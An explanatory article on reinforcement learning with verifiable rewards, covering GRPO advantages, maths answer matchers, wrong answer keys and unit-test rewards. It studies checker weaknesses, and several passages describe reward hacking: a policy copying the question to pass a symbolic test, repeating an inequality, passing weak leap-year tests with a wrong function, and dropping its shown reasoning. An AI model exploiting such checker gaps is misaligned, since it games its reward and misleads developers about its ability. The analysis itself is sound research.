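# Human-written answer checkers in the training of reasoning models

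## What is a verifiable reward, and which parts of it do people write?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a computer program check and score each output. The model attempts a task, such as a competition maths problem. The program compares the attempt with an answer key or runs it against a set of tests, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits the method with the recent progress of these models.

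Most papers call the scoring program a verifier; "checker" is a plainer name. It is useful because nobody has to grade the millions of outputs that a large training run produces. Before training, people wrote most of the exam questions and their answer keys, many of the tests for programming problems, the code that checks whether two formulas are equal, and the rules for what counts as success.

### One training step

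Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each sampled attempt a rollout. Suppose the task is to count the positive divisors of 360, and the answer in the key is 24. A language model picks its words partly at random, so eight rollouts on this task will differ. Say two end in 24 and six in some other number. The checker ignores the reasoning in each rollout, extracts the final answer, and returns a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

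A reward of 1 means little in isolation, since the policy may solve the task nearly every time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced a now widely used way of putting rewards in context, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each rollout with the others on the same task and gives it a number called the advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

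Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Some software divides by seven instead of eight for the standard deviation, which would give +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention and group size among the things that affect the estimate.

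If a share p of the group passes, the formula gives each pass an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. A single success among eight rollouts gets +2.65, while seven successes get +0.38 each and the lone failure gets −2.65. The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages, so a checker that assigns +1 and −1, as the one in *DAPO* (2025) does, produces the same advantages as one that assigns 1 and 0.

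The update then changes the policy's weights to make the words in rollouts with positive advantages more probable and the words in other rollouts less probable. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the procedure takes the ratio of its new probability to its old one and multiplies it by the advantage. It then adjusts the weights to raise the average of these products. A limit on the ratio keeps any one update small. With the common limit of 0.2, once a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, raising it further in that update does not increase the average. Many versions also penalise the policy for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.

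Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, because the checker scores only the final answer. If a rollout makes a mistake halfway, corrects it and answers 24, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. These effects should partly average out over many rollouts, which is one reason the method needs so many. The first model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained on 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million graded outputs.

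### Groups that all pass or all fail

If all eight rollouts pass, the mean is 1 and r − mean is zero for each of them. If all eight fail, the mean is 0 and the difference is again zero. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as 0. The task then contributes nothing to the update, even if the checker graded all eight rollouts correctly, because no rollout scored higher than another.

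This wastes a lot of computing. To avoid this, *DAPO*, by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, sampled extra tasks and discarded every group with a uniform result before the update. When the team added this filter as the last of several changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school competition, rose from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any of the changes, though the order in which the team added them may have affected its size.

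The chance of a mixed group depends on the number of rollouts as well as the difficulty of the task. A policy that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts, and about a 73% chance in 64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per task than older algorithms used. Suppliers of training tasks use similar numbers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and several said a task should have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

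A run of failures is also ambiguous, because the rewards are the same whether the task is too hard for the policy, the answer key is wrong, or the checker rejects the way the policy writes its answers. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero was acceptable only if a second person had solved the task without seeing the answer.

### Where the method came from

The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" was introduced in 2024 by *Tulu 3*, a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, though the idea is older. The standard method before it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used a learned reward model. People compared pairs of outputs, a second neural network learned to predict their preferences, and the policy trained on those predictions. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function, which gave a reward of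 10 for a correct output and 0 for any other. The paper described this method as a simplified form of earlier work.

The training set held about 30,000 tasks. Roughly half were maths problems with known answers, taken from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and half were instructions with constraints that a script could test. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two in the main comparison, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, and its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. In an experiment that trained only on GSM8K, the team also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's. This did worse than the checker alone, and the team wrote that it "seems to introduce more noise".

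*DeepSeek-R1* made the method famous two months later. It describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rule-based rewards alone, without first being shown worked solutions written by people. Training raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper avoids learned reward models on reasoning tasks mainly because "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", where reward hacking means collecting reward in some way other than doing the task. It adds that retraining a reward model "necessitates substantial computational resources" and complicates the training process.

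The finished R1 model also had to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, which no simple rule can test, so DeepSeek still used learned reward models in the last training stage. The developers used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. GRPO does not require a checker, and in *DeepSeekMath* the same algorithm used scores from a learned reward model.

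### Four kinds of checker and their human-written parts

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a rollout and tests whether it equals the one in the answer key. A test suite runs a program that the policy wrote and compares its behaviour with the expected results. A proof kernel, such as that of the proof language Lean, checks mechanically whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. A format checker looks for required features in the output, such as tags around the reasoning. Similar checkers test whether an output satisfies a stated constraint or follows the rules of a puzzle.

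A verifiable reward has several parts, and a person may have written any of them. The reference is what the checker compares an output with. The specification is the precise statement of what counts as success, which may differ from what its author had in mind.

| Checker | Reference | Comparison program | Settings | Libraries underneath | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Answer key | Code that extracts, tidies and compares answers | Numerical tolerance, accepted notations, time limit | Algebra software, formula parser | The final answer equals the key |
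| Test suite | Inputs with expected results | Harness that runs the program | Time and memory limits | Compiler or interpreter, test framework | Every test passes within the limits |
| Proof kernel | Formal statement of the theorem | The kernel | Permitted axioms, time limit | Library of formal definitions | The formal statement itself |
| Format checker | List of required features | Pattern-matching script | Strictness, size of the reward | Text-processing library | Every required feature is present |

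The references come from different sources. DeepSeek took its 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, and about 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, each with a set of unit tests, from real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The official tests for 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites were not public, so DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs that generate test inputs. The developers then discarded tests that correct submissions failed and kept those that exposed faults in incorrect ones.

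Developers sometimes change the reference answer to suit the checking program. *DAPO* collected maths problems through web scraping and manual annotation, but the answers came in too many notations to parse reliably. It used a language model to rewrite questions so that each answer became a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new question was a + b + c. This makes the comparison program almost trivial, but it also makes the questions slightly artificial.

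Writing the comparison program involves many small decisions. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes an answer matcher as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalises it and compares it with the key under some notion of equivalence, and points out that each step is a design choice. The settings are also choices, such as the tolerance in one matcher Xin examined, which treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. The libraries matter too. Xin had to keep to one version of a parsing component for the audit because its behaviour differs between versions.

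People also choose the size of the format reward. *DeepSeek-R1* gave format and accuracy equal weight. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 task generators with checkers, gave 0.2 for correct format and 1.0 for a correct answer. A smaller format reward can still affect the policy as much as a larger one. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and four of them have the right format, the GRPO formula gives those four an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, whether the format reward is 0.2 or 1.0.

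Some checkers work without an answer key. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 training environments by hand, each with a text template, a program that generates problems and a checker. Their Sudoku checker tests whether the grid obeys the rules, so it accepts any valid solution without storing one. For calculus, the program picks a function and differentiates it, and the policy must recover the original, so the checker doesn't have to integrate. The researchers wrote rules instead of answers, and one set of rules works for an unlimited number of problems.

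Writing tasks and checkers has become a business. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and said quality control was more of a bottleneck than finding experts. Part of the difficulty is that a task's instruction, starting configuration and reward must all agree on the initial conditions and the finishing point, as *UI-Mate* (2026) notes. Its developers, who train models to operate software through its screen interface, automated the work. They required every checker to return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a known finished state. They then tested separately whether the checker captured the instruction, since a checker can pass both tests and still check for the wrong thing.

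### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

A false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepts. With the tolerance Xin found, an answer of 10,001 passes when the key holds 10,000, because the two differ by only 0.01%. A false negative is a right output that the checker rejects. Xin found popular answer matchers that accept an expression but reject it when a full stop is added. Both errors arise when the program reads and compares answers, though its arithmetic may be exact. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* is therefore too generous in calling the checker in mathematics and code "exact".

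The true reward is the reward that a perfect checker would give. For the answer 10,001, the actual checker gives 1, but the true reward is 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that what "perfect" means depends on what the designer wanted. Suppose a rollout simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and arrives at 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. The true reward is 1 if the designer wanted right answers, but 0 if the designer wanted valid reasoning, in which case a checker that accepts the answer has produced a false positive.

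Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter: the reference, the extraction and configuration of the answer matcher, the checker or test suite itself, and any access that lets the policy tamper with the checker or its surroundings. The table above does not cover this access, but it also results from someone's decision about which files a program may touch. GRPO treats mistaken and correct rewards the same way, so it reinforces whatever the checker accepts. The effect on learning depends on the kind of error.

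A checker's scope is the set of tasks and properties it can test. An answer matcher can check "How many primes are there below 100?" against a key of 25, but it can't check a proof that there are infinitely many primes. DeepSeek left proofs out of its maths training data because their correctness was hard to determine. Stojanovski and colleagues made it a design principle to include only tasks that a program can check without human judgment. Tasks outside a checker's scope are absent from training, so they produce no wrong verdicts and the checker's error rate doesn't reflect their absence.

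### Two possible limits

Checkers might hold a model back because they cover only some tasks or because of who wrote them, and the two limits are easy to confuse. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people at "any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", however hard the task is for humans, and names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct. If that is right, the most important questions are which tasks can be checked and whether skills learned on them carry over to tasks that can't.

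The person who writes a test suite can forget a case, an answer key can contain mistakes, and experts can write only so many tasks in a year. These problems limit a model much more than the author's own inability to solve a task does, because checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. For example, someone who could never find a route that visits every point in a large network exactly once can still write a few lines of code to check whether a proposed route does so.

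A developer can change who writes a checker without changing which kinds of claims it can check, and vice versa. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write checkers for thousands of theorems. Each checker tests whether a proposed mathematical object is a counterexample. One of the paper's authors independently judged 177 of the policy's outputs and disagreed with the checkers on four. Although a model wrote these checkers, they were still limited to claims that a program can settle by examining a concrete object. A developer who replaces an answer matcher with Lean extends checking to proofs, while people may still write the statements to prove.

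## How does a maths answer matcher decide that an answer is right?

Matching answers is difficult mainly because the same number or formula can be written in many ways, and the program has only a string of characters to work with. The matcher in *ReSI-Math* (2026), for example, handles multiple-choice options, whole numbers, decimals, fractions, roots, coordinates and symbolic expressions.

Suppose the task is to find the probability that two dice add up to a multiple of three. Of the 36 equally likely outcomes, 12 qualify, so a rollout may end in 12/36, while the answer key has 1/3. The policy gets its reward only if the matcher treats the two fractions as equal.

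### Finding the final answer

The program has to find the intended answer among the many numbers in the rollout. Developers usually instruct the policy to put the answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source matcher, searches the text for a list of patterns, starting with the most specific. If a pattern occurs several times, it tries the last occurrence first. It keeps the first candidate it can convert into an expression for SymPy, a Python algebra library. In the dice example, it should extract 12/36. A cruder program that took the last whole number in the text would extract 36 and reject the answer.

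Poor extraction can distort results badly. Hugging Face used to run a public leaderboard on which models had to end with the words "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." The old matcher found no answer in many outputs that used a box instead. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that re-scoring 3,751 models on 1,324 hard competition problems with a new matcher raised the average score by 4.66 points and almost tripled the scores of DeepSeek's models. Better parsing and comparison also contributed to these gains. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

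### Comparing 12/36 with 1/3

The program next normalises the answer by removing or rewriting details that shouldn't affect its value. Math-Verify turns "10 cm" into 10, "x = 1" into 1 and 10% into 0.1, but these steps don't change 12/36.

The simplest comparison tests whether the model's answer and the reference answer are the same string. A matcher that used only this test would reject "12/36" when the reference is "1/3", and some matchers do use only this test. PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, includes a reward function for MATH that compares answers symbolically if the developer has installed the optional package Math-Verify. Otherwise it strips surrounding spaces and compares strings, so 12/36 would earn no reward.

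A numerical comparison converts both answers to decimals and accepts them if they are close enough. For example, 12/36 matches 1/3 because both come to 0.3333…. The tolerance matters when the model being trained rounds its answer. If it writes 0.33333 for 1/3, it is off by one part in 100,000, which a tolerance of one part in 10,000 allows. The default relative tolerance in *(Math) Evalution*, a matcher from the Hong Kong research group HKUST-NLP, is one part in a billion, and CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* rounds to six decimal places. Under either of these settings, 0.33333 does not match 1/3.

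The last test is symbolic. The program subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the result and checks whether it is zero. For 12/36 − 1/3 this repeats the numerical test, but it also works on formulas with variables. It can show that (1 − p²)/3 equals (−p² + 1)/3, even though neither has a single numerical value. Simplification sometimes takes a long time, so Math-Verify sets a time limit.

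A matcher that tests only whether an answer equals the key can accept a wrong answer. If a task asks for the factors of x² − 9, a policy could pass a purely symbolic test by copying x² − 9 from the question, because it equals the factored form. Math-Verify guards against a similar trick with inequalities. If the key is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the answer 1 < x < 2, because a policy asked to solve an inequality might just repeat it. It accepts the interval when the key is the inequality. Hugging Face also advises developers to turn off some repairs of malformed LaTeX when the verdict is used as a reward, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX. The required form could matter in the dice question too. If it asked for a fraction in lowest terms, 12/36 would be wrong, and accepting it would be a false positive.

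### Testing matchers with rewritten keys

Xin found a way to test matchers without having anyone judge the answers. Xin rewrote an answer key without changing its meaning, for example by adding a line break after ½, and submitted the result as if a policy had written it. Because the meaning is unchanged, the answer is still correct and any rejection is a false negative. To find false positives, Xin changed the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a whole number, and checked whether the matcher still accepted the result.

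The audit used 4,990 keys and 43 rewriting rules, and collected 307,420 verdicts. Xin generated 2,000 of the keys because sets and intervals were too rare in the existing datasets. A rejection counted as an error only if the matcher was supposed to support that kind of notation.

| Matcher | Rewrites accepted | Inputs with a verdict | Unreduced fractions such as 12/36 | Share of failures from whitespace and punctuation |
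|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's | 95.2% | 100% | All rejected | 50.3% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic tests | 87.3% | 87.3% | No verdict | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 100% | All accepted | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | 100% | All rejected | 74.1% |

The cascade correctly judged every rewrite it could parse, but it failed to parse the others, including every unreduced fraction. A training program that scores a missing verdict as 0 would penalise these answers as if the cascade had rejected them.

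Surprisingly, the simplest program, the string normaliser, has the highest score. This is partly because it isn't claimed to support unreduced fractions, so rejecting all 2,062 of them didn't count against it. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but the number of inputs behind each acceptance rate varies from 22,953 to 31,266. Without the artificial keys, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade scores slightly higher than the normaliser. In another comparison, the two Math-Verify configurations were run on the same 31,266 rewrites and gave different verdicts on 49.9% of them, though some of these were in notations that the plain-expression version doesn't support.

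The 93.0% figure for whitespace and punctuation applies to only one configuration and depends on the mix of rewrites. About half of that configuration's inputs (15,704) were whitespace or punctuation changes. It rejected 37.2% of them and only about 3% of the rest, so the weakness is real, but a policy that rarely puts a full stop or line break after its answer would rarely trigger it. It is also unclear how many developers use this configuration. Xin calls it the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default combines LaTeX and plain-expression extraction.

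Xin notes that the audit included no training runs or closed systems and did not estimate the effect on any model's benchmark score, and that deciding which notations a matcher should support was a matter of judgment. Xin considers the results a lower bound on the false negatives in real outputs, because real outputs vary in more ways than the audit's rewrites. This doesn't quite follow, because real policies may use the troublesome notations less often than the audit did.

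### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The cascade is also the matcher that accepts 10,001 for a key of 10,000. Its numerical test passes an answer if

|answer − key| / |key| ≤ 0.0001

If the key is 5,000 and the policy answers 5,001, the relative difference is 1/5,000, or 0.0002, and the test fails. If the key is 10,000 and the policy answers 10,001, the relative difference is exactly 0.0001, and the test succeeds. Symbolic subtraction would give 1 instead of 0, but the cascade accepts the answer before reaching that step.

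The margin grows with the key. For a key of 250,000 it is 25 in either direction, so the matcher accepts 50 wrong whole numbers. In Xin's tests, the cascade accepted no off-by-one answers for keys below 10,000 and all of them for keys of 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate for off-by-one answers, 16.0%, is therefore the share of keys in the sample that were 10,000 or more. The other three matchers rejected every off-by-one answer.

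This error is systematic, meaning that it depends on a property of the task or the output and so keeps recurring. AIME problems would never trigger it, because their answers are whole numbers no greater than 999, but a set of counting problems with large answers could trigger it constantly. Tightening the tolerance to one part in a billion raises the threshold for the error from ten thousand to a billion, but also makes the matcher reject more rounded decimals. It would be better to compare whole numbers exactly and keep the tolerance for decimals.

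### How often matchers reject real answers

Rewritten keys show which notations a matcher can read, but not how often models use them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three matchers on answers that models had produced. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer agreed with the key. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, including some from general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

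The researchers measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the matcher accepts. A recall of 0.86 means that the matcher rejects 14% of right answers. On maths, precision was 0.99 or higher for all three matchers. Recall was lower and more variable. These are the figures for answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
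|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl, mainly string matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The paper's introduction gives an average recall of 86%, but only verl's results on the four maths sets match that figure. The other two matchers average 92% and 93%. The rejected answers included 45° where the key was π/4, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n.

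Recall was much worse on the general science questions, which also cover subjects such as finance. Even the best matcher rejected 42% of right answers. Precision stayed at 0.98 or above, so the matchers were nearly always right when they accepted an answer. But high precision is easier to reach when most of the answers are right. Also, GPT-4o compared answers with the key, so an answer that agreed with a wrong key counted as right.

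Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower for stronger models. They explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult for the rules to compare. A matcher might therefore become less reliable as a policy improves, although this part of the study compared different models rather than following one policy through training.

### What the rejected answers looked like

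Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied answers that a matcher had rejected in *TinyV*. They sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems from the Big-Math collection, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Prime Verifier, a rule-based matcher often used in training, rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in a box. Two language models re-examined these and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

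The body of the paper shows that 38.5% of the responses the matcher rejected were false negatives. The abstract wrongly describes this as over 38% of all the model's responses. The team sampled at least a million responses, so the 87,000 false negatives make up less than 9% of them. The matcher can have accepted no more than about 774,000 responses, so it rejected at least 87/(87 + 774), or roughly 10%, of the right answers. That is close to the measurements on other data. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and accepted no wrong ones.

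The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the answer. For one problem, the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting, including missing spaces and different delimiters, came second, and mathematical notation came third. The order differs from Xin's results because Xin's rules generated the variations, while here they came from a model and the people who wrote the keys.

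Some of these rejections are debatable. One answer was 85.71 for a key of 600/7, and another was 1.3% for a key of 1.27%. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would allow the first, but the second is off by more than 2%. A third answer gave the inequality k < −5 for a key of (−∞, −5), which is the kind of answer Math-Verify is designed to reject. How many rejections count as false negatives depends partly on how much variation the task's author meant to allow.

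### Training with the rejected answers restored

False negatives can create groups in which every reward is 0, and the policy learns nothing from these groups. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems and re-examined the rewards afterwards. Early in training, Prime Verifier could mark half of the problems as having no correct rollout, when only about 35% actually had none. By the end of training, 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for the other had received at least one false negative.

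False negatives also tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight rollouts, though the shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of it. If every answer in a group uses a notation the matcher can't parse, the matcher rejects them all, including the correct ones.

To correct the rewards, the team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model called TinyV. It checks only the answers that Prime Verifier has rejected, and changes the reward to 1 for any it classifies as correct. The researchers trained the same two Qwen models with and without TinyV, on 5,000 problems chosen because they produced false negatives. TinyV increased the computation by about 6%. The table shows the final accuracy in percent.

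| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The 10-point gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems the team assembled from cases where Prime Verifier had rejected a right answer. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the maths model. The AMC scores imply a test of 83 problems, so the general model's loss there amounts to one problem.

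The smaller gains may understate the improvement, because the team graded MATH, AMC and OlympiadBench with Prime Verifier, which wouldn't have given full credit to a policy that had learned to solve more problems with hard-to-match answers. On the other hand, the training problems were unusually prone to false negatives, and an ordinary dataset would have fewer lost rewards to restore. The results support the idea that restoring lost rewards helps, especially on answers that are hard to match, but they don't show a large general improvement in mathematical ability.

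### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfect matcher gives wrong rewards if the answer key is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from a set of school word problems. Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there, and the question is how many he brought. The right answer is 6, but the key says 9, so the matcher rejects a policy's answer of 6 (a false negative) and accepts 9 (a false positive).

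*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) distinguishes grader errors from benchmark errors when it re-grades apparent mistakes by models. A grader error occurs when the problem and the reference solution are sound but the evaluator rejects a correct answer. A benchmark error is a fault in the problem or the reference solution, such as a missing assumption. Grader errors are fixed by changing the program, but to fix a benchmark error someone has to work through the mathematics again.

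Wrong keys are common even where experts wrote the problems. Epoch AI's 2026 review of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics, found errors in 42% of the problems, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). Of the 350 problems, 135 were revised and 12 were removed. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found more faulty questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of easy problems, even after an earlier team had revised it. These audits covered benchmarks, so they don't give an error rate for training data, which developers may check less carefully.

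*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, reports wrong and inconsistent answer keys in the model's training data. One language model solved each problem, and another compared its answer with the key. About 80% of the problems passed on the first attempt. The rest got four more attempts and then, if necessary, sixteen. A problem passed if any attempt agreed with its key.

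This procedure can't distinguish a wrong key from a problem that is too hard for the solving model, so it may discard some of the most useful tasks. Repeated attempts also make a wrong key more likely to pass. On a multiple-choice question with four options, at least one of sixteen random guesses would match a wrong key about 99% of the time. A capable model doesn't guess at random, but it might still make the same mistake as whoever wrote the key.

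*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trained models on deliberately wrong answer keys, describes matching errors as "often fixable engineering issues" and large-scale annotation errors as a persistent bottleneck. Matching errors do seem fixable when they come from stray full stops, but less so when answers are in ordinary language, because rules can't cover them all. Matching errors and annotation errors can also be hard to tell apart. Gupta and Joshi note that when the team collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false keys, 16.4% turned out to be right, because the original key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

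### Right answers from unsound reasoning

The matcher compares only the final answer, so invalid reasoning can earn a reward even when the key is correct and the matching is faultless. In the dice example, a policy could generate the argument that every third whole number is a multiple of three, so the probability must be 1/3. The answer is right, but the argument is invalid because some totals are more likely than others. The same argument would give 1/5 for multiples of five, when the true probability is 7/36.

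Sound reasoning presumably reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so over many tasks the reward should still favour it. A single reward is weaker evidence of sound reasoning, especially on hard problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people examined the reasoning behind 117 right answers to olympiad-type problems and judged it sound in only 49.6% of cases. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the language model Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the problems and the judges were different.

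Stronger models made such errors too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) selected 32 problems on which every right answer from a baseline model rested on invalid reasoning. Among the right answers from other models, the share with invalid reasoning ranged from 13.8% for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose the set for this weakness. All of the models date from 2025.

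A model can also stop showing its reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model on longest-increasing-subsequence problems, which ask for the longest rising sequence that can be left after deleting items from a list. The reward depended only on the final answer. After a few updates, the model dropped its reasoning and wrote short answers. It gave the right answer more consistently than before training, but was worse at identifying the subsequence itself.

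## Which wrong programs pass unit tests, and which right ones fail?

Two correct programs for the same task can differ even more than two forms of one formula, so a test suite checks only a program's behaviour. But the tests can cover only a few of the possible inputs, and they may check for things that weren't in the task description.

### From test results to a reward

Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A leap year is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The policy writes this in Python, where % gives the remainder of a division:

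```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The suite has three unit tests, each of which runs the function on one input and stops with an error if the result is wrong:

```python
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

All three pass, so the policy gets the full reward. The function is still wrong, because it treats 1900 as a leap year. The tests include a century year, but it is one for which the short rule gives the right answer.

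The usual formula multiplies the test results. If o is 1 for a test that the program passes and 0 for one that it fails, the reward for m tests is

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

The reward is 1 only if the program passes every test. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard way to train software agents, which are models that read, edit and run code over many steps. Developers of models for short competition problems use a similar reward. For example, Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* used a reward of 1 for passing all of a problem's tests and −1 for a wrong answer. Problems had hundreds of tests on average.

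Another option is to set the reward to the share of tests passed. A function that always returns True would then score 2/3 on the leap-year task. This helps when no rollout passes every test, but it counts tests instead of requirements, and one requirement may have a hundred tests while another has one. In large software projects, most tests also check features that worked before the policy changed anything. When the *CodeLift* team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on such tasks, performance soon collapsed under the share-of-tests reward. The all-or-nothing reward raised the model's score on a software-repair benchmark from 26.0% to 34.6%. The team's own method, which gives less weight to redundant and easy tests and rewards useful intermediate steps, reached 38.3%. None of these formulas would help with the leap-year function that passes every test.

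### Code coverage and the ability to reject wrong programs

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. The leap-year function has a single line of logic, and the first test executes it, so coverage is already 100%. More tests don't necessarily help either. The wrong function would fail a test for 1900, but it would pass all 199 tests in a suite with one for each year from 1901 to 2099, because every fourth year in that period is a leap year.

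Mutation testing is a more direct measure. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤, and counts how many of the altered programs the tests reject. Deleting the century rule from a correct leap-year function would produce the policy's function, which the three tests would accept.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, compared these measures on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. They generated hundreds of extra tests per problem, then looked for a small selection that would work as well as the full suite. One selection preserved branch coverage, meaning that it followed every path from a decision point that the full suite followed. Another rejected the same mutants as the full suite, and a third rejected the same wrong programs written by other language models.

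| Tests | Average number per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Selected for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Selected for rejecting mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Selected for rejecting other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 76.2% |

The full suite lowered GPT-4's score by 12.2 points. The selection with the same branch coverage lowered it by only 2.4 points, while the one based on real wrong programs, which had two or three more tests per problem, lowered it by 9.7. ChatGPT's scores followed the same pattern. The most useful tests were apparently those aimed at mistakes that models make, which whoever writes an exam-style problem may not foresee.

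### HumanEval+ and MBPP+

The full suite is called HumanEval+. To build it, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT read each reference solution and write about 30 inputs. A program then produced about a thousand more by altering these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplied the expected results.

One error this exposed was in a function that should return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. On HumanEval's own inputs, the elements still came out in the right order.

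GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, or from about 145 solved problems to 125. Almost all of the 26 models scored lower, some by more than others. ChatGPT had tied with one open model and beaten another on the original tests, but both open models scored higher than it did on HumanEval+.

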